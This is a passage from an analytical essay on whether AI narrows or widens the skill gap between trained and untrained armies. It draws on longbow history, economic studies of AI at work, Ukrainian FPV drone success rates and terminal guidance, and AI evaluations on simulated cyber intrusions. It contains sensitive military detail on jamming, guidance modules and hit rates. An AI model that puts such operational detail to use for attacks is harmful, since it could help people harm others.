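But an army needs more than access to a model. Using AI at scale takes a great deal of computing power, which Scharre compares to factories in the industrial age. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running thousands of copies day and night is expensive, so a rich state can run more of them. This is why Scharre wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China even though the two countries' models are nearly equal. Data is scarce too, and Tsvok predicts that the system with more of it, and a better understanding of it, will win. Neither shortage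 matters much for a small drone, because its guidance runs on a cheap onboard computer. It is therefore more plausible that AI will narrow the gap in skill between pilots than between large headquarters.

### Longbows and muskets

The gun's replacement of the longbow is the classic example of a machine taking over a hard-won skill. English archers practised from boyhood, and kings passed laws requiring it, because a war bow took years to learn to draw and shoot well. The historian John Guilmartin argued in the 1970s that a drill sergeant could turn a recruit into a reasonable gunner in a few days, while a good archer needed a whole way of life. In the 1590s the English government ordered its trained militia to exchange bows for guns. On this account, a lifetime of practice lost most of its military value because gunpowder, which a state could buy, replaced the archer's strength.

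Historians dispute how much shorter training explains why the musket replaced the longbow. Guns also pierced armour better, and if the musket was simply the better weapon, we can learn little about skill from its success. English soldiers disagreed at the time about which weapon was better. In 1590 Sir John Smythe published a book defending the bow, and Sir Roger Williams published one favouring the musket. Thomas Esper argued in the 1960s that the bow was still superior in most respects and that the English had stopped practising. If he was right, archery was already in decline when the gun replaced it.

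Guns probably did not make armies less skilled either. Loading a musket with a lit match in one hand was slow and dangerous. In the 1590s Dutch commanders began drilling their men to fire in rotating ranks, so that some were always ready to shoot, and a Dutch manual of 1607 divided the handling of a musket into more than 40 positions. A musketeer needed less personal skill than an archer, but his company had to train together a great deal. If AI follows the same course, armies will care less about how well each pilot flies and more about how well they organise large numbers of machines.

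Horowitz uses the longbow differently, as the new weapon that beat the mounted knight. He treats knights as an example of a leading military power that changed too slowly. The longbow levelled the field against them even though it took years to master.

### Who wins once everyone has it

Horowitz, Petraeus and Scharre each expect some kind of skill to decide who wins once the technology has spread. Horowitz thinks it will be what he calls organisational capital, the ability to change how a force works about as fast as technology changes. His example is Prussia, which beat France in 1870 with the railway, the rifle and the telegraph. The Germans had invented none of them but worked out how to use them with troops in open order.

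Petraeus told the House of Lords that the decisive advantage will belong to institutions that learn faster than their enemies. Petraeus and Flanagan predict that the side that best works out how to command machines will win, provided it also has plenty of them. A commander would have to settle in advance what the machines may do. They might be allowed to strike armoured vehicles moving inside a set corridor, for example, but need a person's confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital. A good captain can use judgement to interpret a vague order, but software that is out of contact will act on the order as written, so giving orders looks harder than before.

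Scharre supports the levelling claim on technology but weakens it on skill. He expects swarms to coordinate in ways that human pilots never could, which suggests that software will take over some skills. But he agrees with Biddle that methods are important, so he expects the military that adopts AI best to come out ahead. He worries that American forces will adopt it badly because procurement is slow and the services cling to old identities. That is a good reason to doubt that the old American advantage will last, but little reason to think that untrained forces will match trained ones.

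To make the strongest case for levelling, one therefore has to go further than any of them and argue that an army can buy good organisation too, perhaps as a finished system with the tactics already built in. This isn't absurd, since Palantir already supplies Ukraine with its software. But Iraq also bought advanced air defences, and got far less out of them than the much poorer North Vietnam got from its own. The argument would be convincing if a badly organised army bought such a system and then fought about as well as a well-organised one.

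## The case that AI makes human skill more valuable

An army that bought a finished system with the tactics built in would still have to tell it what to achieve, what losses to accept and what to leave alone, and notice when it was working from bad information. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay think these jobs grow as machines take over the rest. Goldfarb studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Lindsay is a political scientist at Georgia Tech and a former US Navy intelligence officer. They published their argument in *International Security* in the winter of 2021–22, after setting out its main steps in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

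### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, such as whether a photograph shows a tank or what the weather will be. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters.

*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short version of the argument in The National Interest, uses the example of an umbrella. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, carrying an umbrella is a nuisance of 1, and getting wet is a nuisance of 5. Going without the umbrella has an expected nuisance of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so it is worth carrying. For someone who minds getting wet only half as much, the expected nuisance is 0.75, and that person is better off leaving it at home. Both people have the same forecast, and a better one wouldn't settle which of them is right about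 how bad it is to get wet.

Machine learning makes prediction easier. When something becomes easier to get, people usually want more of whatever they use with it, just as they buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. An organisation that can make many more predictions needs more data to base them on and more judgement to decide what to do about them. Goldfarb and Lindsay think armies have seen similar changes before. Engines and guns took over much of the action, and then satellites and sensors took over much of the data collection. Each time, people moved to other tasks, and the growth in surveillance data led to larger headquarters with better-educated staff.

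They make a big exception for tasks where people can define their judgement precisely in advance, because a machine can then apply it thousands of times without asking again. Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks work this way, according to a 2022 Georgia Tech summary of the research. The mining company has plenty of reliable data about its routes, and people rarely need to step in unless something blocks the road. Whether a military task fits the exception therefore depends on how good the data are and how easily someone can define the judgement beforehand.

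| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement easy to define** | Machines can do it: logistics, administration | Machines are risky: they may hit the wrong target |
| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People do it better: strategy, command |

A hypothetical supply officer has to decide how many truckloads of shells to send to an artillery battery tomorrow. Software can forecast demand fairly well from months of records of what similar batteries fired on similar days. The officer has to judge how much worse it is to send too few shells than too many. If being a truckload short is nine times as bad as sending one too many, the officer should send enough to cover demand on nine days out of ten. The officer makes this judgement once, and the software can apply it to every battery every night.

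Suppose software forecasts that an attack on a town has a 60% chance of success, and that the losses in lives and ammunition will be the same whether it succeeds or fails. The attack is worth making only if the town is worth more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times, those losses. If an improved model raises the forecast to 70%, the threshold falls to about 1.4. The new forecast changes the decision only for someone who values the town at between 1.4 and 1.7 times the losses. A general who values it at three times the losses will attack on either forecast, and a minister who values it at less than the losses will refuse on either. The 60% forecast is also unreliable, because few past attacks closely resemble this one and the defender can bring up reserves as soon as it notices the preparations.

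### Why war is short of both

Commercial AI works in fairly stable conditions, with common standards and courts to enforce contracts, but in war the enemy tries to make the data worse. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that an enemy facing a system good at solving one problem "will attempt to change the problem" by inventing tactics missing from the system's training data or by corrupting the data itself. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, adds that agencies can't collect everything and that secrecy rules keep them from combining what they have.

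Judgement is also harder in war because allies, ministers and generals want different things, and their aims change as the war goes on. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine. Goldfarb and Lindsay blame Russia's own failure mainly on the insularity of its leaders, which better data analysis wouldn't have fixed.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies that adopt AI will become more complicated and depend more on their people, including junior ones. The US Marine general Charles Krulak called a junior leader whose decisions can have political consequences a "strategic corporal". In Goldfarb and Lindsay's version, the corporal must also be able to judge whether the data behind a prediction are any good, and to reprogram the system when something unforeseen happens. Since the force now depends on this judgement, the enemy will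 attack it with disinformation and by presenting morally awkward targets.

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, connects this argument to Biddle's theory and expects AI to make dispersed forces even harder to coordinate. If so, Biddle's modern system becomes harder to carry out just as it becomes more necessary, which benefits well-trained armies.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "judgement". In the umbrella example, judgement is only a preference, and even the general of a badly trained army knows which town he wants. If AI needed only preferences from people, it could still remove the advantage of skilled forces. The argument therefore depends on a more demanding kind of judgement, the ability to turn an aim into instructions that still work in an unforeseen situation and to recognise when a prediction no longer applies. Trained people are probably better at this,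 but Goldfarb and Lindsay reason from economics and history, and they don't compare trained and untrained forces using the same AI.

The war with Iran offers suggestive evidence at best. Writing for Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay notes that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, and he credits decades of investment and experience. A very experienced force can evidently use AI on a large scale, but this war didn't test whether an inexperienced one could do the same with the same software.

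### Who gains in civilian work

Economists have run the comparison that is missing for armies, by giving the same AI to strong and weak workers and measuring who improves.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced resolved 30% more, while the best agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. If the best agents' speed hardly changed, the ratio of problems they resolved per hour to those the weakest resolved fell by nearly a quarter.

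The assistant worked roughly as the levelling case predicts. It learned from examples of human work and seems to have passed good agents' habits on to the others. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the software failed, agents who had been using it still did better than before they had it, so they had learned some of the skill themselves.

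A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba also found a narrower gap between weaker and stronger workers, but partly because the strongest did worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the company gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 recently hired customer service agents for four weeks in early 2024. Agents with the lowest previous customer ratings improved most. The top fifth received worse ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. They seem to have spent longer on other chats while a customer waited. An army that narrowed its gaps this way would have weakened its best units. However, all of these agents had less than a year's experience, so the top fifth were talented beginners, not veterans.

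AI can also make education matter less. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,174 adults worked on a workplace business problem. Better-educated participants outscored the others by 0.548 standard deviations without AI but by only 0.139 with it, a gap about three-quarters smaller. Education still made a difference when everyone then did a further exercise without AI. This matters for soldiers, who may lose their AI to jamming during a fight.

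The best-known result in the other direction comes from Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 owners of small businesses, such as restaurants and poultry farms. A randomly chosen half got a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and the rest got ordinary business guides. Over the next two months the assistant had no detectable average effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15% better with the assistant, and the others did about 8% worse. Taking those figures at face value, the ratio between the two groups' performance grew by a quarter, almost the reverse of the result among the American support agents.

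The weaker owners had asked similar questions, received similar advice and made changes just as often as the stronger owners, but they chose different advice. They tended to cut prices and buy advertising, which lowers income or raises costs if the business has some other problem. The stronger owners picked advice that fitted their situation, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access."

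In the customer support studies, the AI's suggestion was usually good enough to send, so a novice could gain by accepting it. The Kenyan business owners received a list of plausible ideas and had to know which to ignore. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between easy and difficult judgement. War involves both kinds. Software that identifies a vehicle gives one answer, but when software drafts three plans, someone has to choose among them. However, the Kenyan experiment used a 2023 model, and a better one might have asked about the business and left out the bad ideas.

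Using AI well may take a different skill from existing expertise. In a randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. The people who gained most were good at questioning the model and checking its answers, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made their results more equal. A long-serving army might therefore have no head start with AI unless it teaches this skill, and an army of beginners could close some of the gap with good procedures.

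AI can also hide a lack of skill until the task changes. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment with 59 American computer science students, some of whom used AI coding agents. At first the agents masked differences in the students' background skill, but the students who used agents understood their programs less well and so found the programs harder to extend.

There is modest evidence that AI raises the value of some human abilities. Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024), in *Complement or substitute?*, examined about 30 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and found that jobs involving AI more often asked for analytical thinking, teamwork and resilience. This correlation may reflect other differences between companies that adopt AI and those that don't, and of these skills only resilience clearly came with higher pay. The study also doesn't show whether strong or weak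 workers gained more.

None of these people faced an opponent trying to mislead the AI, which is the condition the military argument depends on most.

### When models start to choose

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about systems that classify, translate and forecast. They expected people to keep deciding which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take, but models now make some of those choices.

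*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose experiments well. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as training a language model, and gave each participant a budget of 40 hours on one powerful chip. The participants, human or model, chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each model was compared with the best attempt at each problem by a group of 24 human experts. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

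Choosing an experiment means deciding what to find out next with limited resources, as an intelligence officer does when choosing which of three suspicious villages to watch with one drone. Goldfarb and Lindsay treated this kind of decision as a job for people, but a model now does a version of it better than specialists. In 2022, Lindsay asked when machines would take over judgement, or whether parts of it could never be automated.

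In a headquarters, it may be hard to separate prediction from judgement, and an essay published by CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects the line between them to blur as commanders come to rely on AI. When a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets or plans for people to approve, offers a commander three plans, it has already left out others, which is itself a judgement. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) goes further, arguing that when language-model agents combine the data and manage the battle, human judgement is too far removed from the outcome to do its job. Armies might therefore stop using human judgement even if it is as valuable as Goldfarb and Lindsay say.

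Defenders of the complement view can reply that choosing experiments differs from setting aims and from reading an enemy who lies. TasteVal partly supports them, because the researchers supplied the problem and a reliable score, so the models never had to decide which goals to pursue. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. With so few problems the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts always had the score. The strongest experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, while another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. A headquarters that receives one striking report needs the same caution. Neither the models nor the experts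 produced fundamentally new ideas, so the models' failure to do so is not evidence of a human advantage.

The reply holds for setting aims, however good the models become. Lindsay calls deciding "what is worth killing and dying for" a judgement that AI can't make. A model could produce an answer, but the people accountable for a war should have the authority to choose its aims. This reserves very few jobs for people, though. A cabinet and a handful of generals could set the aims for an army whose soldiers had little training.

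The corporal's position is much less secure. Goldfarb and Lindsay assumed that automation requires people to define their judgement precisely beforehand. A conventional program needs exact rules, but a language model can take a commander's intention in ordinary words and apply it to a case that nobody foresaw, which is what armies train junior leaders to do. If models came to do this reliably under fire, machines could handle a good deal of the "difficult judgement", and skill would matter in fewer people instead of more. Having many competent sergeants and captains would then no longer be one of a professional force's main advantages. Models' success on research problems is still far from showing that they can do this.

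Deception is a better argument for the complement view, though weaker than it first appears. Poor data handicap people too, and the forecasts of early 2022 show how badly experts can misread an enemy. A fair test would give people and models the same unreliable reports, and military planning experiments are only beginning to do this. Still, an enemy, unlike a research problem, changes in response to being studied. When the AI is cheap and widely available, the enemy can also buy a copy, try decoys on it until one works, and then use that decoy against every unit that relies on the same model. A single decoy is less likely to fool every human crew, because crews make different mistakes.

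Software that copies human skill therefore copies its blind spots too. If an enemy introduces a new plywood decoy, an army whose people can spot the trick and quickly change the system might lose a few drones. An army that bought the same system but has nobody who understands it would keep attacking the decoys until the supplier sent an update.

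## Can AI stand in for a trained operator?

Flying a small drone into a target is among the easiest military skills to measure. One person steers, a flight lasts minutes, and the drone either hits or misses. Ukraine builds these drones by the million, so there are many flights to count. If cheap AI can replace a trained person anywhere in an army, the evidence should appear here first.

### From launch to impact

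In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes the work of a Ukrainian FPV drone team he spent six months with in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. An attack began when a higher headquarters asked for one. The team prepared a drone and checked whether it worked, since about a quarter had a fault that kept them on the ground. The pilot then put on goggles showing the view from the drone's front camera and flew it to a target up to ten kilometres away. The drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator watched the video and pictures from other drones and told the pilot where to go. In ideal conditions the team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact.

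First-person-view (FPV) drones are awkward to fly. They descend from racing and stunt drones, which can't hover or go slowly, and even experienced pilots regularly hit trees and power lines. Kateryna Bondar found in dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that the signal can also lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot has to aim ahead of it.

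A drone is hardest to control in the last few hundred metres of its flight. As it drops towards the ground, hills and buildings cut off its radio signal. Russian troops also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. At 100 km/h a drone needs about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres, and the pilot may have no control during that time. Jajcay's team sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and let momentum carry it in, which is much less likely to work on a doorway than on a truck.

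Terminal guidance covers those seconds. With a widely used Ukrainian system called VGI-9, the pilot flies towards the area and searches for a target in an enlarged corner of the picture. If jamming starts before the pilot finds one, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot has locked on to a target, the drone steers itself, so a jammer that reaches 300 metres does little against a drone that locked on from a kilometre away. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards a weak spot. On the module made by The Fourth Law, the pilot locks on with a single switch. One algorithm then follows the target in the picture while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves.

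The software replaces only the pilot's skill at final steering, under jamming, toward a target that may be moving. The pilot still has to bring the drone within sight of the target and recognise it.

### Drones per hit

The clearest figures on how much a pilot's skill matters come from Defense News' *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025). It interviews "Alex", an analyst who supports pilot training in Typhoon, a special unit of Ukraine's National Guard that works only with unmanned systems. He put the success rate at about 70–80% for the best FPV drone pilots, 40–50% for mid-level ones and as low as 20% for new ones. He said it takes at least three months to train someone from nothing to beginner level.

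The rise in success rates from 10–20% to 70–80% with AI-assisted navigation, which Steckler cites, comes from Bondar's March 2025 report for CSIS. She adds that soldiers could learn to use the software in 30 minutes to a day. Dividing 1 by the success rate gives the average number of drones an army must launch for each hit. The top three rows of the table use Alex's estimates, and the others use the rates Bondar collected.

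| Who is flying | Success rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| New pilots | 20% | 5 |
| Middling pilots | 40–50% | 2–2.5 |
| The best pilots | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |
| Crews in general, no AI | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots, no AI | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Crews with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

A novice therefore needs about five drones to do what takes fewer than one and a half with an ace pilot or AI guidance. CSIS similarly reports that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine.

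Cost per hit also suggests that guidance substitutes for skill. Jajcay puts the materials for one flight at about $500, so a novice who hits 20% of the time spends $2,500 per hit, and an ace who hits 75% of the time spends about $670. If the $300 guidance module that Steckler describes raises the novice's hit rate to 75%, each hit costs about $1,070. Adding $300 to a $500 drone pays for itself only if it raises the hit rate by a factor of 1.6. The novice would need to go from 20% to 32%, but the ace would need to go from 75% to 120%, which is impossible. Even at $100, the upper end of the price that Bondar heard for The Fourth Law's module in 2025, the ace would need to reach 90%. On cost per hit alone, guidance is therefore a bargain for novices but hardly worth buying for aces. This calculation leaves out the crew's time and danger, and it assumes that jamming doesn't lower the ace's hit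 rate.

There is also a limit to how far AI could widen the gap on this task. On Alex's figures, the ace hits 3.75 times as often as the novice. Nobody can hit more than 100% of the time, so that ratio has to shrink once AI lifts the novice's hit rate above about 27%. Good pilots could then keep their full advantage only by using AI on targets that beginners couldn't attempt, and hit rates don't measure how hard a target is.

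### Jamming and skill

None of these figures comes from a controlled test, which would give new and experienced crews the same type of drone, with and without guidance, in the same sector and month. Alex was estimating from experience in his own unit, and he called the question complicated before answering. Bondar's interviewees came from several military organisations and companies and agreed with one another, but some of those companies sell the modules.

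The two sources also disagree about the best pilots. One puts their success rate at 70–80%, which would mean AI has caught up with them. The other gives highly skilled pilots only 30–50%, which would mean AI far outperforms them and they have as much reason as anyone to want it. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* gives 20–40% for both armies, which is consistent with both. The figures differ partly because people count different things. In Jajcay's records, 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded, but the rate fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference.

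His records also make it possible to roughly separate the effect of jamming from that of skill. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties. If guidance software had made the team immune to jamming and changed nothing else, and the jammed flights had otherwise gone like the rest, the team would have scored 43 hits in every 69 flights, or 62%. That would close more than half the gap between the team's actual 43% and the 75% or so that guided drones are supposed to achieve, without any improvement in the pilots' flying.

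But resisting jamming is also partly a skill. Alex explained that the Russians lack the power and people to run their jammers all day and night, so they often wait until they know someone is flying. A pilot who hits on the first attempt has finished before the jamming begins. Typhoon's analysts also work out which frequencies the jammers have missed, and pilots change the parts on their drones to use them. A pilot who succeeds 75% of the time can't be losing 31% of flights to jamming, as Jajcay's team did. The two units fought in different places and months, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that good pilots lose fewer drones to jamming. Guidance software gives a beginner some of that ability without the experience.

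Fibre-optic drones offer another check on whether jamming alone explains the gap between beginners and aces. They trail a thin cable instead of using radio, so they can't be jammed, and the pilot steers all the way to the target. In Alex's estimate, 40–50% was the best anyone could achieve with them, since artillery, bad weather and other Ukrainian drones all cut the cable. A member of a Ukrainian drone unit told TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Fiber Optic Drone War* that unskilled pilots lose a lot of these drones too. In Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*, the head of a drone company gave 10–30% for Ukrainian crews at up to 15 kilometres, depending on the unit and the maker. For Russian crews he gave 80% at up to 20 kilometres, a figure he took from intercepted radio traffic. Even without jamming, something other than AI evidently makes a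 very large difference, whether training, cable quality or both.

A drone can also hit a target without destroying it. Bondar's interviewees expected a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank, but perhaps not where the armour is thin. In an invented example, guided drones and drones flown by an ace both hit 75% of the time, but a guided hit destroys the tank one time in four and the ace's well-placed hit destroys it one time in two. The army then needs about 5.3 guided drones for each tank destroyed, compared with 2.7 flown by the ace. The difference would mostly disappear against an ordinary truck.

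### The sceptics of 2025 and the drones of 2026

Jajcay came home with a lower opinion of FPV drones than people might get from videos of successful strikes. Most of his team's flights were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and fewer than one in ten did something that only an FPV drone could do. A mortar shell costs less than $100, and a well-trained mortar crew can hit a target in under five minutes, in the dark and despite jamming. He advised NATO armies to buy more mortars and a few high-quality guided weapons. He objects more to the weapon than to its operators, but if most flights only repeat a strike, raising their success rate from 43% to 75% matters less than it seems.

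The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, doubted the software itself. According to its report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing them for almost two years called the technology "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres, although CSIS had reported an average of one kilometre three months earlier. The head of another company said that the Russians put their jammers along the front line instead of next to the target, which would cut off many drones soon after launch, before the pilot had anything to lock on to. In early 2024 a Russian Lancet, a heavier attack drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved into a pile of debris at the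 last moment.

The manufacturer who called the technology raw said terminal guidance generally did work on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances. A year later, it spread most dramatically on those drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that Jajcay was right at the time but that the technology has since largely solved the jamming problem he described. According to Axe, short-range FPV drones began getting AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front got it in spring 2026.

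The Hornet is the best-documented of these. It is a small fixed-wing drone, made by a company Eric Schmidt founded, with a range of more than 200 kilometres and software that can detect, follow and attack a target by itself. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 at targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. The figure doesn't include a hit rate, but Ukraine would be unlikely to launch 110 a day if few reached their targets. Russia has similar weapons. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U, which picks its own targets, and the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026.

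By late 2026, AI guidance had moved from the laboratory to the battlefield. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that both sides use it and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

A Russian security official told the state news agency Tass that most long-range Ukrainian drones follow pre-programmed routes, but that people still steer some of those sent against the most valuable targets. If he was right, Ukraine saves its pilots for the flights where a miss would matter most.

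Closer to the front, pilots still fly most of the time. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Cable and software are alternative ways to counter jamming, and the Guard has mostly chosen cable, which needs a pilot for the whole flight. There are signs that radio-controlled drones were becoming harder to use, which would explain the choice. In Kyiv Post's *‘Smarter, More Advanced, More Modern’*, a member of the Typhoon unit said it aimed to hold its success rate steady while Russia kept adding jammers.

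The two trends are fairly consistent with each other. AI has so far done best where targets are easy to recognise and it is difficult to keep a pilot in contact with the drone. A drone can't trail a cable for 200 kilometres, and trucks on a supply road are large, familiar shapes that software can learn. Soldiers hiding under trees a few kilometres away are much harder to recognise, and a pilot watching through a cable-connected drone is still a good way to find them.

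### What the crew still has to do

For *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), Kyiv Post interviewed nine experienced Ukrainian pilots at a competition in May 2026. Almost all of them said the best pilots are deadly because of their tactics, knowledge of Russian countermeasures, and understanding of electronics and radio waves, rather than fast reflexes. One said that a brilliant flyer who doesn't understand the electronics or the situation on the ground needs someone else to hand him his drone "on a plate". Terminal guidance automates steering, so if these pilots are right, it automates the less important part of their work.

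Crews still have to find targets, though software can now do more of that work. Bondar found that the range of onboard recognition had increased from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average, but decoys and camouflage still fool it. The Hornet also searches for targets on its own. Short-range crews still need to know which tree line is worth searching, and they usually learn this from a reconnaissance drone with its own trained pilot.

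Automation seems to make route planning more important. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told Bondar that he gets a 15 to 20 page plan before each mission, covering air defences, satellite images and radar data minute by minute. A long-range drone's route usually has more than 1,000 points to get it around Russian air defences. The drone can follow much of the route without a pilot because analysts and intelligence officers have already done the difficult thinking. On short flights the crew does this planning itself. When the drone is flown by cable, the crew has to avoid roads, power lines and other Ukrainian drones' flight paths.

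Repair takes skill too. Alex said that FPV pilots also have to be "a bit like engineers", able to find out why a drone won't fly and fix it in the position. Pilots would have less of this to do if factories built better drones, and Jajcay expects that they will. But Alex also described a test in which the makers of ground robots, who knew the machines better than anyone, had to drive them from a dugout, using only the robot's camera and a drone overhead to see. They weren't allowed to walk the ground first, and several robots got into serious difficulty.

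Crews also have to stay alive while the enemy hunts them. AI helps a little by shortening attacks. A novice who needs five flights of 15 minutes spends 75 minutes on a target that a guided drone would hit in about 20. But the crew still has to choose a cellar and decide when to leave it. One of the nine pilots listed readiness for Russian counter-strikes among the main reasons a team succeeds, and said the first thing a new pilot has to overcome is fear.

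The claim that training now takes a day or less refers to learning the autonomous functions, which Ukrainian schools teach alongside manual flying. A sergeant among the nine pilots thought a new pilot needs about 90 days of combat flying to become decent. Even a Russian arms-industry source quoted by ISW, who had reason to exaggerate, claimed only that AI would shorten an operator's training by one to two months. Alex allowed at least three months to reach beginner level, so this saving would cut that time by between a third and two-thirds. That would help an army fighting a long war, but the army would still need a training system.

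Skilled drone units continue to invest in pilot training. According to LB.ua (2026), Lasar's Group, one of the five Ukrainian units that have destroyed the most enemy equipment, still runs the training programme it has been developing since 2022. It dropped its secrecy partly because it needed more recruits. Coordinating drones with infantry and artillery is a separate skill, and a guidance module does not help with it. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gives this coordination more credit than the drones for Ukraine's recent improvement.

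### Fighter pilots and racing drones

Fighter pilots take years to train, so software that replaced them would save far more training than software that replaced drone pilots. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, set an AI built by Heron Systems, a small company, against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The AI won all five dogfights. However, the rules allowed only guns, and the software always knew exactly where its opponent was, which no radar can guarantee. In 2023 an AI flew a modified F-16 in close combat manoeuvres against a crewed one over California. Safety pilots sat in the AI's aircraft and never had to take over, but DARPA didn't say who won. These trials show that software can handle an aircraft in a close fight, but not that it can do the rest of a fighter pilot's job, such as deciding whether a radar contact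 is hostile.

Drone racing is closer to FPV flying, and its results are public. ESA (2025) reported that a drone built at Delft University of Technology had beaten human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi, the first time an autonomous drone had done so in an international competition. In a January 2026 rematch, Minchan Kim, the human world champion, beat a drone from another team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine final. DroneDJ reported that they were tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the last race and couldn't recover.

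The best software and the best human pilot are about equal on a course with fixed gates, no jamming and no one shooting. One gate in nine races does not show that people have pulled ahead again, just as the Delft win did not show that they had fallen behind. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, notes that Kim knew the course by heart, and a combat pilot seldom gets that chance. The more important detail for military purposes may be that the machines became faster and steadier than the year before almost entirely through better software, according to the organiser's chief executive (DroneLife, 2026). Software is the part that an army can copy. But racing tests only flying skill, which the Ukrainian pilots rank well below knowing the enemy.

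### Cyber operators

Military cyber operators break into computer networks to spy on them or disable them, and they are scarce because the work takes years to learn. AI has gone further in this work than in drone warfare, where it handles only the last stretch of an operation. In tests, AI models have carried out whole cyber operations.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through one from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

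In a test like this the model works alone, so it should matter very little whether a novice or an expert starts it. This makes it a purer case of AI replacing a trained operator than anything in the drone figures. But the conditions favoured the model. Experts had built the network with a sequence of weaknesses for the attacker to work through, and AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. A military operator who gets in but is detected within an hour has often failed, so the test left out much of what such operators train for.

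Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation that includes work on real software and hardware, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The best human specialists therefore probably still have work that the models can't do, but this may not last, since the score on hard challenges more than doubled in one model generation.

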